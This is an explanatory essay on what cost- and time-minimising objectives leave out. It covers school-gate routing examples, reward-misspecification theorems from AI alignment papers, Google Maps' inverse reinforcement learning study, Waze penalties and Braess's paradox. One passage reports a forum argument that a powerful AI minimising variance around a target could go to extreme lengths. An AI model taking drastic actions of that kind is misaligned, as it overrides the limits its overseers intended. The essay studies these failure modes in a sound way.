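# What cost-minimising and time-minimising algorithms leave out, and how to find out what they optimise

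## What an optimisation algorithm is told, and what happens to everything else

An optimisation algorithm is a procedure that searches a set of possible plans for the one with the best score. Navigation apps use them to choose routes, school districts to draw up bus timetables, and energy planners to decide which power stations to build. A van with twenty-five stops can visit them in more orders than any computer could check one by one, so the field of operations research works on finding good plans without checking them all. Somebody writes the scoring rule before the search begins, and the algorithm does not change it. Whether the people affected would have chosen the best-scoring plan depends on what went into the score.

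The objective function is the formula that gives each possible plan a single number. The algorithm makes that number as small as it can if it stands for minutes or cost, or as large as it can if it stands for something like profit. A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet whatever its score, such as a bus carrying no more children than it has seats. An attribute is a feature of an outcome that someone cares about, such as minutes, noise or crash risk. An omitted attribute is one that appears in neither the objective function nor the constraints.

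### A route past two school gates

Suppose a driver can take a 20-minute route that passes two school gates, or a 22-minute route that passes none. If the objective function counts only minutes, the routes score 20 and 22. The algorithm returns the 20-minute route, and would do so even if that route passed ten gates.

Now let each gate add *w* minutes to the score:

score = minutes + *w* × gates

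The 20-minute route scores 20 + 2*w* and the 22-minute route scores 22, so they tie when *w* is 1. The algorithm returns the 20-minute route if a gate counts for less than one minute, and the 22-minute route if it counts for more. The roads, the schools and the search procedure are the same in both cases.

The number *w* is a weight, which sets how much one attribute counts in the objective function. Weights are often in some other unit, usually money. If a minute costs 30 cents and a gate costs 45 cents, dividing the second weight by the first gives an exchange rate of 1.5 minutes per gate. An exchange rate is the amount of one attribute that counts the same as one unit of another. At this rate the 20-minute route costs $6.90 and the 22-minute route costs $6.60, so the driver takes the longer route and avoids the schools. Doubling both weights would double both totals but leave the choice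 of route the same, because the choice depends only on the ratio between the weights.

A constraint would be blunter. If no route may pass a school gate before nine in the morning, the algorithm returns the route without gates whether it takes 22 minutes or 52. In effect, the exchange rate is infinite. People may want this, or it may be an accident of how someone phrased the rule.

Few people could say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid passing a school gate, but their choices give some evidence of it. A driver who knows both routes and takes the slower one to avoid the gates values avoiding a gate at more than a minute. Researchers use the same reasoning on a larger scale when they learn an objective from recorded journeys, or when they test how much crash risk a self-driving car's reward function (the objective function of a system that learns by acting) allows.

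Counting school gates is a simplification, because the driver presumably cares about the danger to children, which is greater at half past eight on a school Monday than during the August holidays. The gate count is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want. Nearly every objective function contains proxies, because danger, comfort and fairness cannot be measured directly.

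### Five ways for information to go missing

A score can fail to reflect something that people care about in at least five ways.

1. Nobody put the attribute in the objective function. The school gates in a minutes-only score are the plain case.
2. The constraints or the data lack it. Even with a weight of ten minutes per gate, the algorithm will route traffic past a school that opened after the last update of the map. A low bridge that is missing from the road data does the same to a lorry, because the constraint that should have ruled out the road is not there.
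3. A proxy has taken its place. The formula counts gates, and the danger to children goes up or down with the time of day while the count stays put.
4. It belongs to people whom the chooser does not count. The saved minutes go to the driver, while the noise and the risk fall on the families at the gate. Economists call this an externality: an effect on people who did not make the choice and whose interests the chooser leaves out of account.
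5. The weights, or the habit of adding people together, hide it. A formula that charges six seconds per gate does contain the gates, yet they will hardly ever change a route. Likewise, a timetable that saves one minute for each of ninety-nine families and adds an hour for the hundredth lowers the total by thirty-nine minutes, so a score based on the total records an improvement.

These problems need different fixes. Adding a term to the formula won't correct an out-of-date map, and updating the map won't help families whose interests nobody counts. Trade-offs hidden in the weights are perhaps the hardest to notice, because the formula looks complete. The designers can truthfully say they considered the school gates, however little weight they gave them.

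### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

Proxies have a well-known weakness called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The philosopher Sven Neth gives the usual version in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026): when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart's own wording was narrower. According to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for the sake of control. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the failure as overuse. The metric helped to improve the system at some stage, but people kept using it until further optimisation was ineffective or harmful.

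*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes ineffective optimisation from harmful optimisation. A planner might accept only plans that score in the top tenth on the proxy, then the top hundredth, then the top thousandth. If very large mismatches between proxy and goal are rare, stricter selection eventually stops bringing any benefit. If they are common enough, stricter selection makes the expected result worse for the goal. In a planning office, ineffective optimisation wastes computer time, while harmful optimisation means that upgrading to better software leaves people worse off.

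Goodhart's law concerns the quantities inside the objective, but optimisation also affects those outside it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) pointed out that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other unconstrained variables to extreme values, and someone may care about one of those. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

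This is to be expected because an omitted attribute has a weight of zero, so the algorithm will trade any amount of it for even the smallest gain in an attribute that has a weight. Under the minutes-only score, a route that passes ten more school gates ranks higher if it is one second faster.

### A model of competing attributes

Russell's "often" leaves open when the omission does real damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) answers this question with a small mathematical model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind a person giving a goal to an AI system, but the mathematics does not depend on this. Neth points out that the same model can represent proxies in other settings, such as schools that aim at test scores.

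The model represents the world as a list of *L* numerical attributes. True utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise whenever any attribute rises. A state of the world is feasible only if *C* is at or below zero, so once the limited resource runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person writes an objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and rises with each of them. The algorithm then moves the world through feasible states, along any path, until the objective approaches its highest feasible value.

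Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, because every attribute uses some. The freed resource could then go to an attribute in the objective. That would raise the objective, so the supposed final state could not have been the best one.

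The theorem makes Russell's remark mathematical and replaces his "often" with specific conditions. One condition matters a great deal for routes. The proof requires that a little of one attribute can be traded for a little more of another. A driver choosing between two roads can't make such small trades, so the fastest route may pass two gates when the worst possible route would have passed nine. With few options, the omitted attributes take whatever values the winning plan happens to give them. The more options there are, and the finer the differences between them, the closer the choice comes to meeting the theorem's conditions.

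Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result is unsurprising, and that a state with the omitted attributes at their minimum need not be bad. Their example of a system that ranks videos or posts for users shows the harm it can do. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four quantities to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

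The best feasible state has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (4, 4, 5, 5), where the first two numbers are revenue and engagement quality. These floors and the starting point are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The floors are needed because the model requires the cost to fall as an attribute falls, but a square grows again below zero. The starting total is 18 and the squares sum to 82, so some of the resource is unused. The table shows one path that wastes nothing.

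| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score in the objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the narrow objective works well at first. It uses up the slack and reaches the true optimum, but nothing in the score indicates this. After that, the score keeps rising while the true total falls, slowly at first. The trade-off is worst at the last step, where the score gains about 0.14 and the true total loses almost 1.9. Someone who judged the system by its early results would have approved of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own run, and every pair of attributes they tried as the objective ended in a loss.

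Their second theorem generalises this. It assumes a condition that mathematicians call compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. When it holds, fully optimising any objective that leaves something out will end at or below any given level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, when the condition fails, one can construct an incomplete objective, and a path for the algorithm, that keep returning to acceptable states.

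A two-attribute example from Neth shows how the floor affects the outcome. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, let a state be feasible when 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and let true utility be *x* + *y*. Starting from (3, 3), maximising happiness alone with a floor of zero for beauty leads to about (4.25, 0), so true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. With a floor of −10, the result is about (4.32, −10), and true utility is about −5.7. The lower floor adds about 0.07 units of happiness and removes ten units of beauty. Lowering it further reduces true utility without limit.

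Neth, however, uses the example against the theorem. If the starting point is instead (2, 2), with a total of 4, and the floor is back at zero, optimising the narrow objective raises the total to 4.25. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and real floors may not be. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. This is a serious restriction, because an incomplete objective can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

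Neth's proposed replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to check. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The first theorem alone then implies that full optimisation leads to a loss compared with the starting point. The ranking example meets the condition, because with diversity at zero the other three attributes can reach at most about 5.8 each, or 17.3 together, which is less than the 18 at the start. In practice, one can ask the people affected whether any gain elsewhere would make up for the attribute going as low as it could go.

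Neth also suggests two ways to measure the damage, by how much worse the outcome is than the best feasible state (5.9 in the ranking example) or than the status quo (3.9). The larger figure is the most it would be worth giving up to find out and optimise what people really want.

An objective that includes every attribute people care about can still lead to bad outcomes if it weights them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that rise with every such attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one of their examples, an automated agent controls a restaurant's budget. Its objective covers both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but for some choices of trade-off, the best plan by that objective gives up satisfaction entirely. They prove that the worst outcome of optimising such an objective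 is as bad as the worst state on the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

In the ranking example, suppose the objective includes all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement quality double. The optimum moves to about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), and the true total is 19.0, still better than the start. If the objective counts them triple, the total is 17.9, slightly worse than the start. The frontier also contains the state (10, 0, 0, 0), so some objective that rises with all four attributes ends with a total of only 10. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but note that the proof does not show how likely they are. In this example, moderate errors in the weights did a moderate amount of damage, which is probably the more common case.

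### When a narrow objective does no harm

Most people who follow a route planner arrive on time and have nothing to complain about. The model also explains this, because its harmful results depend on conditions that are often not met.

Leaving an attribute out of the objective may not change the result if it doesn't compete with the attributes included. If the only road to the destination passes both school gates, the route is the same whether or not the algorithm counts them. If the quiet route is also the fastest, an algorithm that minimises only travel time will choose it. Even when the attributes compete, the included one may matter enough to justify sacrificing the other. In Neth's example, *x* and *y* share a budget of 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. An objective that counts only *y* selects the same state as the full one, because moving a unit from *x* to *y* always increases true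 utility.

A constraint may protect an omitted attribute. If diversity and well-being must stay at 4 or above in the ranking example, optimising the same two-attribute objective ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a total of 19.7. The constraint turns a loss of 3.9 into a gain of 1.7, although the objective still covers only two attributes. The omitted attributes end up at exactly 4, as the first theorem implies, so people who set a legal minimum should expect it to become the normal value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the stricter requirement that omitted attributes stay exactly where they were, and show that every gain in a suitable objective is then a gain in true utility. They concede that this is difficult to arrange for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Constraints in general share this weakness, because somebody has to think of an attribute before they can protect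 it.

The optimisation may also be slight. In the table, the total stays above 18 if each of the two scored attributes is raised no further than about 6.7. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a formal result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law: even with little information about what people want, some imperfect objective improves on the present state, provided the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. An objective that has worked well for years can therefore start to do harm when a stronger algorithm takes over.

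It might seem safer to replace "as much as possible" with a modest target. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, grants that a factory with a target of 15 widgets has less reason to do anything drastic than one that makes as many widgets as it can. But suppose that the score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the output, and that output varies at random. The expected score is then

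−(variance of *v*) − (mean of *v* − 15)²

Once the mean is right, the only way to improve the score is to reduce the variance, and the post argues that a powerful AI could go to extreme lengths to do so. The same arithmetic applies to simpler systems. A bus timetable that penalises any deviation from 8:15, early or late, favours keeping spare buses and drivers in reserve, unless the score also includes their cost.

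### Revising the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to stop treating the objective as fixed. It relies on sensitivity, their term for how much true utility changes when an attribute takes up a little more of the limited resource. In the ranking example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *s* is 1/(2*s*), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, sensitivity is 0.125 for both revenue and engagement quality, and 0.1 for both diversity and well-being.

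The person gives the algorithm an objective made up of the most sensitive attributes, lets it run for a while, then looks at the new state and chooses the attributes again. The paper proves that, near any given state, increasing such an objective also increases true utility. In the example, the designers' choice of revenue and engagement quality was therefore correct until the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities equal 0.1. Past that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, and the designers should have halted the system or changed its objective.

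The guarantee requires that the algorithm lower an omitted attribute only when doing so raises an included one. Without this assumption, an algorithm might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The world must also change slowly compared with the time people need to react. The process converges to the true optimum if each revision includes only the most and the least sensitive attribute and everything else stays constant in the meantime.

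Neth finds this hard to apply because identifying the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them, and true utility too, and people usually use a proxy because they cannot do that. Neth suggests an approach that requires less measurement. People often have a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, even when they cannot say by how much, so they can optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and try to construct a better one. In the ranking example, they would stop soon after the total passed 20. This does not guarantee an improvement, since a bad proxy can do harm from the first step, and it relies on somebody noticing the decline and having the power to stop. Neth allows that an institution may have legal or organisational reasons to keep optimising a measure after it has begun to fail.

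## The fastest route and the route drivers take

One driver's choice of the 22-minute route over the 20-minute one proves little, since the driver may not have known about the faster road. But navigation apps record many millions of trips, and researchers can use these records to measure how often people drive the fastest route and estimate what else they want from a route. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) did both in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They first released the study in 2023, and to their knowledge it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real-world problem.

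The trips came from drivers who were using the app's navigation. Barnes and colleagues threw out trips with loops, poor satellite positioning or unusual length, and kept a sample from a two-week period, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing. The average trip covered 9.7 km in 13.3 minutes. The researchers represented the world's roads as a graph with 200 million states, which are road segments joined by the turns a driver may make. The data on each segment include its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

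Barnes and colleagues compared three objectives. The first counts only predicted minutes, which gives the fastest route. The second adds penalties that Google had tuned by hand for things drivers presumably dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They received these penalties as a finished formula and could not see all the road features behind them. They learned the third objective from the trips.

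### How often drivers take the fastest route

A trip counts as an exact match if the recommended and driven routes consist of the same segments. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Objective | Exact match, driving worldwide | Average overlap, driving worldwide | Exact match, driving in test cities | Exact match, two-wheelers in test cities |
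|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 0.654 | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 0.691 | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned objective | 49.6% | 0.721 | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The fastest route matched the driver's whole route in fewer than four drives out of ten. This is a strict test, because an average drive covers about 100 segments and a different choice at one slip road makes the trip a miss. But drivers who departed from the fastest route went a substantially different way on average. Exact matches have an overlap of 1, so the other trips must have an average overlap of about 0.43 with the fastest route. Two routes with that overlap and equal numbers of segments share about 60% of them.

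Adding the penalties and then learning the objective raised the worldwide match rate by a total of about 11 percentage points. Google usually quotes the gain from learning the objective as 15.9% relative to the penalised baseline, which is a little under 7 points. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports a relative gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers (such as mopeds and scooters). That announcement describes both gains as global, but the study had worldwide data only for driving, and the two-wheeler result comes from its test cities. The hand-set penalties gave a slightly lower match rate for two-wheelers in those cities than travel time alone, possibly because they were tuned with cars in mind.

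An older study found a gap of about the same size with a different measure. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) followed 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and over 100,000 miles. The fastest route, calculated from road speeds, matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 43.1% of trips, and the route predicted by their learned objective did so in 53.0%. Even with this looser 90% threshold, the fastest route failed to predict more than half the trips, although taxi drivers know their city and have good reason to care about time.

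### Working back from routes to an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed sequences of actions, such as the turns of a journey, and looks for a reward function that would plausibly explain them. On a road network, the reward is the cost with a minus sign. Google's researchers built on the maximum-entropy version of the method, which Ziebart and colleagues devised for their study of taxi drivers.

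This version does not assume that people always take the best route. It assumes that they take better routes more often, according to a fixed formula:

probability of a route = e^(−cost of that route) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over all routes

Suppose there are only two routes, with costs of 20 and 22. The probability that a driver takes the first is e⁻²⁰ ÷ (e⁻²⁰ + e⁻²²), where e is about 2.718. This simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, so we would expect the other 12% of drivers to take the second route.

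Now suppose the records show an even split. The formula gives an even split only when the costs are equal, so the first route must have a hidden penalty of 2 minutes. If the routes differ only in travel time and in the two school gates on the first route, each gate counts for one minute, and *w* in the earlier example is 1. A steep hill on the first route would explain the penalty equally well, since many objectives can lead to the same choices.

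A learning algorithm finds the penalty by repeatedly correcting its estimate. Half the drivers pass two gates and half pass none, so the average trip in the records passes one gate. The table shows the model's predictions for different penalties.

| Penalty per gate, in minutes | Predicted share on the first route | Predicted gates per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
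| 1.5 | 27% | 0.54 |

With no penalty, the model predicts 1.76 gates per trip, but the recorded trips average 1, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At a penalty of 1.5, the model predicts too few gates, so the algorithm lowers the penalty. The corrections stop at a penalty of 1, where the prediction matches the records. With many attributes, the algorithm adjusts all their weights at once. In the rule Ziebart and colleagues derive, the correction to each weight is the average amount of that attribute in the real trips minus the amount the model predicts. The model's formula is called "maximum entropy" because, of the many ways to spread drivers over routes that would produce the right number of gates, it selects the one that adds no further preference among the routes.

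The estimate also depends on how strongly drivers react to differences in cost. An even split means the routes cost the same, however strongly drivers react. But if only 27% take the first route, a gate is worth 1.5 minutes according to the table, and only 1.25 if drivers react twice as strongly to each minute as the formula assumes. An exchange rate that researchers infer from choices therefore depends partly on how consistent they assume people are, and Barnes and colleagues tried several settings for that assumption.

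A real city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm has to do the sum in the formula piece by piece. For each recorded trip it goes through these steps:

1. Start with a provisional cost for every segment. Barnes and colleagues started from the fastest route with hand-set penalties.
2. Work backwards from the destination. At each segment, add up e^(−cost) over all the ways of reaching the destination from there, using the totals for the segments that come next.
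3. Turn these totals into a probability for each turn.
4. Work forwards along the trip to find how often the model expects a driver to use each segment.
5. Compare this with the real trip. Lower the cost of whatever the driver used more than the model predicted, raise the cost of whatever the driver used less, and repeat with the new costs.

### What the receding horizon changes

Working backwards through every possible route takes a great deal of computing and must be repeated for each destination. Maximum margin planning needs less computing because it finds only the best route under its current estimate of drivers' preferences and compares that with the route driven. It works poorly on noisy data, and real driving data is noisy because drivers make mistakes and disagree with each other. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning lies between these two methods. It assigns probabilities to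 the options at the next turn and assumes that the driver will follow the best route from there.

Ziebart and colleagues give a small example of how looking only one turn ahead distorts the probabilities. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. At the first junction, the one-turn method gives each of the two equally good turns 50%, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third.

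Barnes and colleagues noticed that these three methods differ only in how far ahead they consider every alternative. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, turns this distance into a setting, *H*. For the first *H* steps away from the route the driver took, it weighs all the alternatives by probability, and beyond that it assumes the lowest-cost route to the destination. An *H* of 0 gives maximum margin planning, 1 gives the Bayesian method, and infinity gives maximum entropy. Barnes compares this to how people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly.

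The best horizon was 10 steps, about a tenth of an average drive, and it made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The effect on accuracy was small. With the most detailed reward function, the exact match rate for driving in the test cities was 46.8% for maximum margin planning, 49.9% for the Bayesian method, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the new algorithm. The new algorithm's gain over maximum entropy has a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, so neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Barnes and colleagues argue that their test is conservative, because the policies they compared probably succeed and fail on many of the same trips. Whether or not the small gain is real, the horizon's main benefit was to make learning feasible for the whole world. The final run still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

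After training, Google's servers calculate and store a cost for every road segment. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary search finds the route with the lowest total cost, just as it would find the fastest one.

### A gate in Nottingham

The learned objective matched more trips than minimising travel time did, but it does not necessarily contain a list of what drivers care about. Barnes and colleagues tried several kinds of reward function, and comparing them indicates where the gain came from. The figures below are for driving in the test cities. All except the baseline use the receding-horizon algorithm.

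| Reward function | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Baseline: fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Separate correction for each road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate corrections together | 50.3% |

A weighted sum of road features, the kind of formula used in the school-gate example, gained less than 3 points over the baseline. Giving every road segment in the world its own correction gained more than 6. Nearly all of the 360 million adjustable numbers in the full worldwide version are corrections of this kind. Much of what the baseline lacked was therefore information about particular roads, which general weights for surface or speed limit could not supply.

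A correction may reflect a pleasant view, an awkward junction or a mistake in the map, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. But an engineer can use it to decide where to look. Barnes and colleagues listed the segments with the largest corrections in several regions and examined what was there.

The study found a road in Nottingham with a gate across it. The gate is never closed according to the study, and almost never according to Barnes. Because of the gate, Google's data wrongly marked the road as private property, which gave it a high cost, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the gated road, so the learned objective gave this segment a large positive reward that offset the high cost.

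The map had the opposite error in Spokane. It showed a stretch of road with flexible posts on it as drivable, and the algorithm learned a large negative reward that kept traffic off it. A road in Syracuse resembles the one in Nottingham but is occasionally closed, so the best correction is less obvious. Barnes and colleagues used fixed road properties and travel times, which means the same number has to apply whether the road is open or closed.

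All three corrections compensated for errors in the map data, which nobody had repaired, rather than reflecting drivers' preferences about gates or posts. A useful check is therefore to compare each segment's learned cost with its cost in the old objective and send someone to look at the largest differences. The researchers picked the largest corrections, so these cases do not indicate what share of the 360 million numbers reflects map errors. The reward functions were also less accurate when Barnes and colleagues tested them outside the regions where they had learned them, which could reflect local preferences or local faults in the data.

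### What recorded trips can reveal

Half of the test drives did not match even the learned objective. Part of this is unavoidable if an app returns one route for everyone. In the two-route example with an even split, the learned penalty is exactly right, but either route matches only 50% of trips. Nobody has established how much of the unmatched half comes from drivers choosing differently from one another and how much from attributes missing from the objective.

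Drivers may also misjudge travel times. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) examines travellers who left at the same time for the same destination but took different routes. One took a route of 13.6 minutes and another a route of 12.6, although a faster one was available. In the study's model, both took the route they believed was fastest. The first expected the chosen route to take 17.7 minutes and the actual fastest route 25.9, while the second expected 12.0 and 18.3 minutes respectively.

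That reading would justify minimising only minutes, at least for these travellers, but it relies on perceived times that the model infers from vehicle tracks. In such a model, a driver who hates a junction looks the same as one who overestimates the delay there. A driver who has misjudged the time would be better off with the app's route, but one who dislikes the junction has good reason to refuse it.

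People can only reveal preferences about things they know. A driver who has never heard that a road has a bad crash record will use it as if it were safe, and an algorithm that learns from that choice will learn to give the risk no weight. The match rate is a flawed measure of quality for the same reason, because an app would score a miss each time it recommended an excellent road that most drivers didn't know. It also leaves out everyone who lives beside the road, since it counts only drivers' choices. Barnes and colleagues accept that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users truly want.

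The trip data may also reflect the app's own advice. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, which the study cites for its trip data, explains that the app collects data while people use features such as turn-by-turn directions, and uses it to suggest faster routes. Many of these drivers may therefore have gone where the app sent them, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. If they did, the records overstate how far people agree with the routes Google Maps recommended at the time, and the objective learned from those records partly copies the one the app already used.

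*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty in a mathematical model of a planner who directs travellers. Each traveller takes either the recommended route or a familiar default. When the two routes are the same, the planner can see which route the traveller took but not whether the advice affected the choice, so only trips where the routes differ provide information about compliance. By the same reasoning, Google's records of drivers who ignored the app are better evidence of preferences than its records of drivers who followed it.

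Many trips seem to have been of the first kind. Barnes and colleagues considered learning to rank the five or so routes that Google's routing service returns, but dropped the idea because in many cases the route the person drove was not among them. This is hard to explain if drivers were just following the app, although live traffic could have changed the recommendation on the day.

Live traffic is another reason for caution about the 38.9% figure. The study's "fastest" route uses travel times that Google estimated from past traffic, while a driver's app could respond to a crash ten minutes earlier. Some drivers who appear to have rejected the fastest route may have taken the one that was fastest at the time. The figure is best read as the share of drives that match the normally fastest route. An experiment that showed similar drivers different recommendations would better separate the effect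 of the app's advice from drivers' own preferences. Barnes mentions such live A/B experiments and says that users benefited, but gives no figures.

### What the companies say they optimise

Google's public descriptions of its default route have come to focus less on travel time. Its help page for eco-friendly routes says that turning on "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" makes Maps consider fuel or energy use in addition to live traffic, the simplicity of the route and road conditions. With the setting off, the page tells users to expect the fastest route. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, in which the existing Maps baseline already penalised things other than time. In March 2026, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) referred only to finding the "best route". Daniel, who runs Google Maps, also announced that the app would begin to tell drivers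 about trade-offs, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll.

Google does not publish an exchange rate between fuel and time. Its stated rule is that Maps recommends the most efficient route when that route has roughly the same arrival time as the fastest one. If the saving is too small or the delay too large, the app shows the difference and leaves the comparison to the driver. Google's *Get an eco-friendly route*, written for software developers, adds that the choice depends on the type of engine. An earlier version of that documentation from Google contains a sample result from which one can work out a rate:

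| Route | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5,412 seconds | 11.02 litres |
| Fuel-efficient | 5,631 seconds | 9.57 litres |

The fuel-efficient route takes 219 seconds longer than the default and saves about 1.45 litres, or one litre for about every two and a half minutes. The default route is better for a driver who would burn more than about 24 extra litres to save an hour, and the fuel-efficient route is better for anyone else. This is one example from a manual, and the app could use a stricter or looser definition of "roughly the same arrival time".

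Press accounts have made the change sound more drastic. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* contradicts Google's stated rule and offers no measurements. The plan also isn't new. Snopes' *Will Google Maps Stop Showing Fastest Routes by Default?* covered it, including the option to switch it off, when Google first announced it. However, BGR's *5 Common Problems With Google Maps (And How To Fix Them)* describes a drive from Akron to Pittsburgh on a route about 15 minutes longer than the usual one and blames the fuel setting. Fifteen minutes stretches the meaning of "roughly the same", but one trip cannot establish that the setting was the cause.

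Apple does not appear to have published a comparable account of how Apple Maps chooses its default route. Waze, which belongs to Google, says it ranks routes by expected arrival time, length, number of road segments, road type, restrictions and the user's preferences, and puts first the route it considers "optimal". Its general description also promises drivers the "most optimal" route, without defining the term. In an unofficial forum exchange, *Trip distance versus trip time?*, one person recalls that users could once choose between the shortest and the fastest route, and suggests that Waze now sometimes favours a more reliable route with a more accurate arrival time.

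When Waze compares routes, it adds penalty time to some of them, according to Wazeopedia, the guide that its volunteer map editors maintain. The penalties range from a few seconds to several hours, and Waze leaves them out of the arrival time it displays. A 20-minute route with a five-minute penalty therefore ranks below a 22-minute route without one, and the driver may never see the 20-minute route. The developers introduced the penalties partly to cope with map data that no editor had corrected, so here too a term in the objective compensates for errors in the map. Waze treats the penalty values as proprietary, and its staff have asked the editors not to share them.

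## Navigation apps and the people who live along the route

A navigation app that had learned exactly what its drivers want from a route would still leave out the effects on families at the school gate, pedestrians trying to cross the road, and other drivers slowed by each extra car. Recording more trips won't add these externalities to the score.

### A new road that makes every journey slower

The delay that drivers cause one another is the easiest of these effects to calculate. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) works through Braess's paradox, a famous example by Dietrich Braess.

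Six drivers travel from A to D, three through B and three through C. Each route has one narrow road (A–B or C–D), which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and one wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. With three cars on each route, the narrow road takes 30 minutes and the wide road 53, so each driver's trip takes 83 minutes.

The authorities then build a road from B to C, which takes 10 minutes to drive plus one minute per car. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. While the new road is empty, that journey appears to take only 70 minutes (30 + 10 + 30), so drivers start to switch.

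| Stage | Through B | Through C | Over the new road | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the road opens | 83 min (3 drivers) | 83 min (3 drivers) | – | 498 min |
| One driver has switched | 93 min (3 drivers) | 82 min (2 drivers) | 81 min (1 driver) | 524 min |
| A second driver has switched | 92 min (2 drivers) | 92 min (2 drivers) | 92 min (2 drivers) | 552 min |

The first driver to switch saves two minutes. But that driver's car is now on the narrow road from A to B, where it adds ten minutes to the journeys of the three people going through B. One of them then switches too, saving a minute, and everybody's journey now takes 92 minutes. No driver can improve on this alone, because going back to an old route would take 93.

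An app that minimised each user's travel time would lead to the same result, and each of its recommendations would be correct. Boyles and colleagues call this state a user equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by changing route alone. They contrast it with the system optimum, which has the lowest total travel time across all drivers. Here the system optimum leaves the new road empty.

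Drivers would reach the least total travel time by themselves if they counted the delay they cause others as well as their own time. With three cars on a narrow road, the journey takes 30 minutes and one more car would delay each of the three by 10 minutes, so the road scores 30 + 30, or 60. A wide road with three cars scores 53 + 3, or 56. An old route uses one road of each kind and scores 116. The new route uses two narrow roads and the new road, and scores 60 + 10 + 60, or 130, so nobody would take it. Boyles and colleagues show that scoring roads this way leads to the least total time in other networks too.

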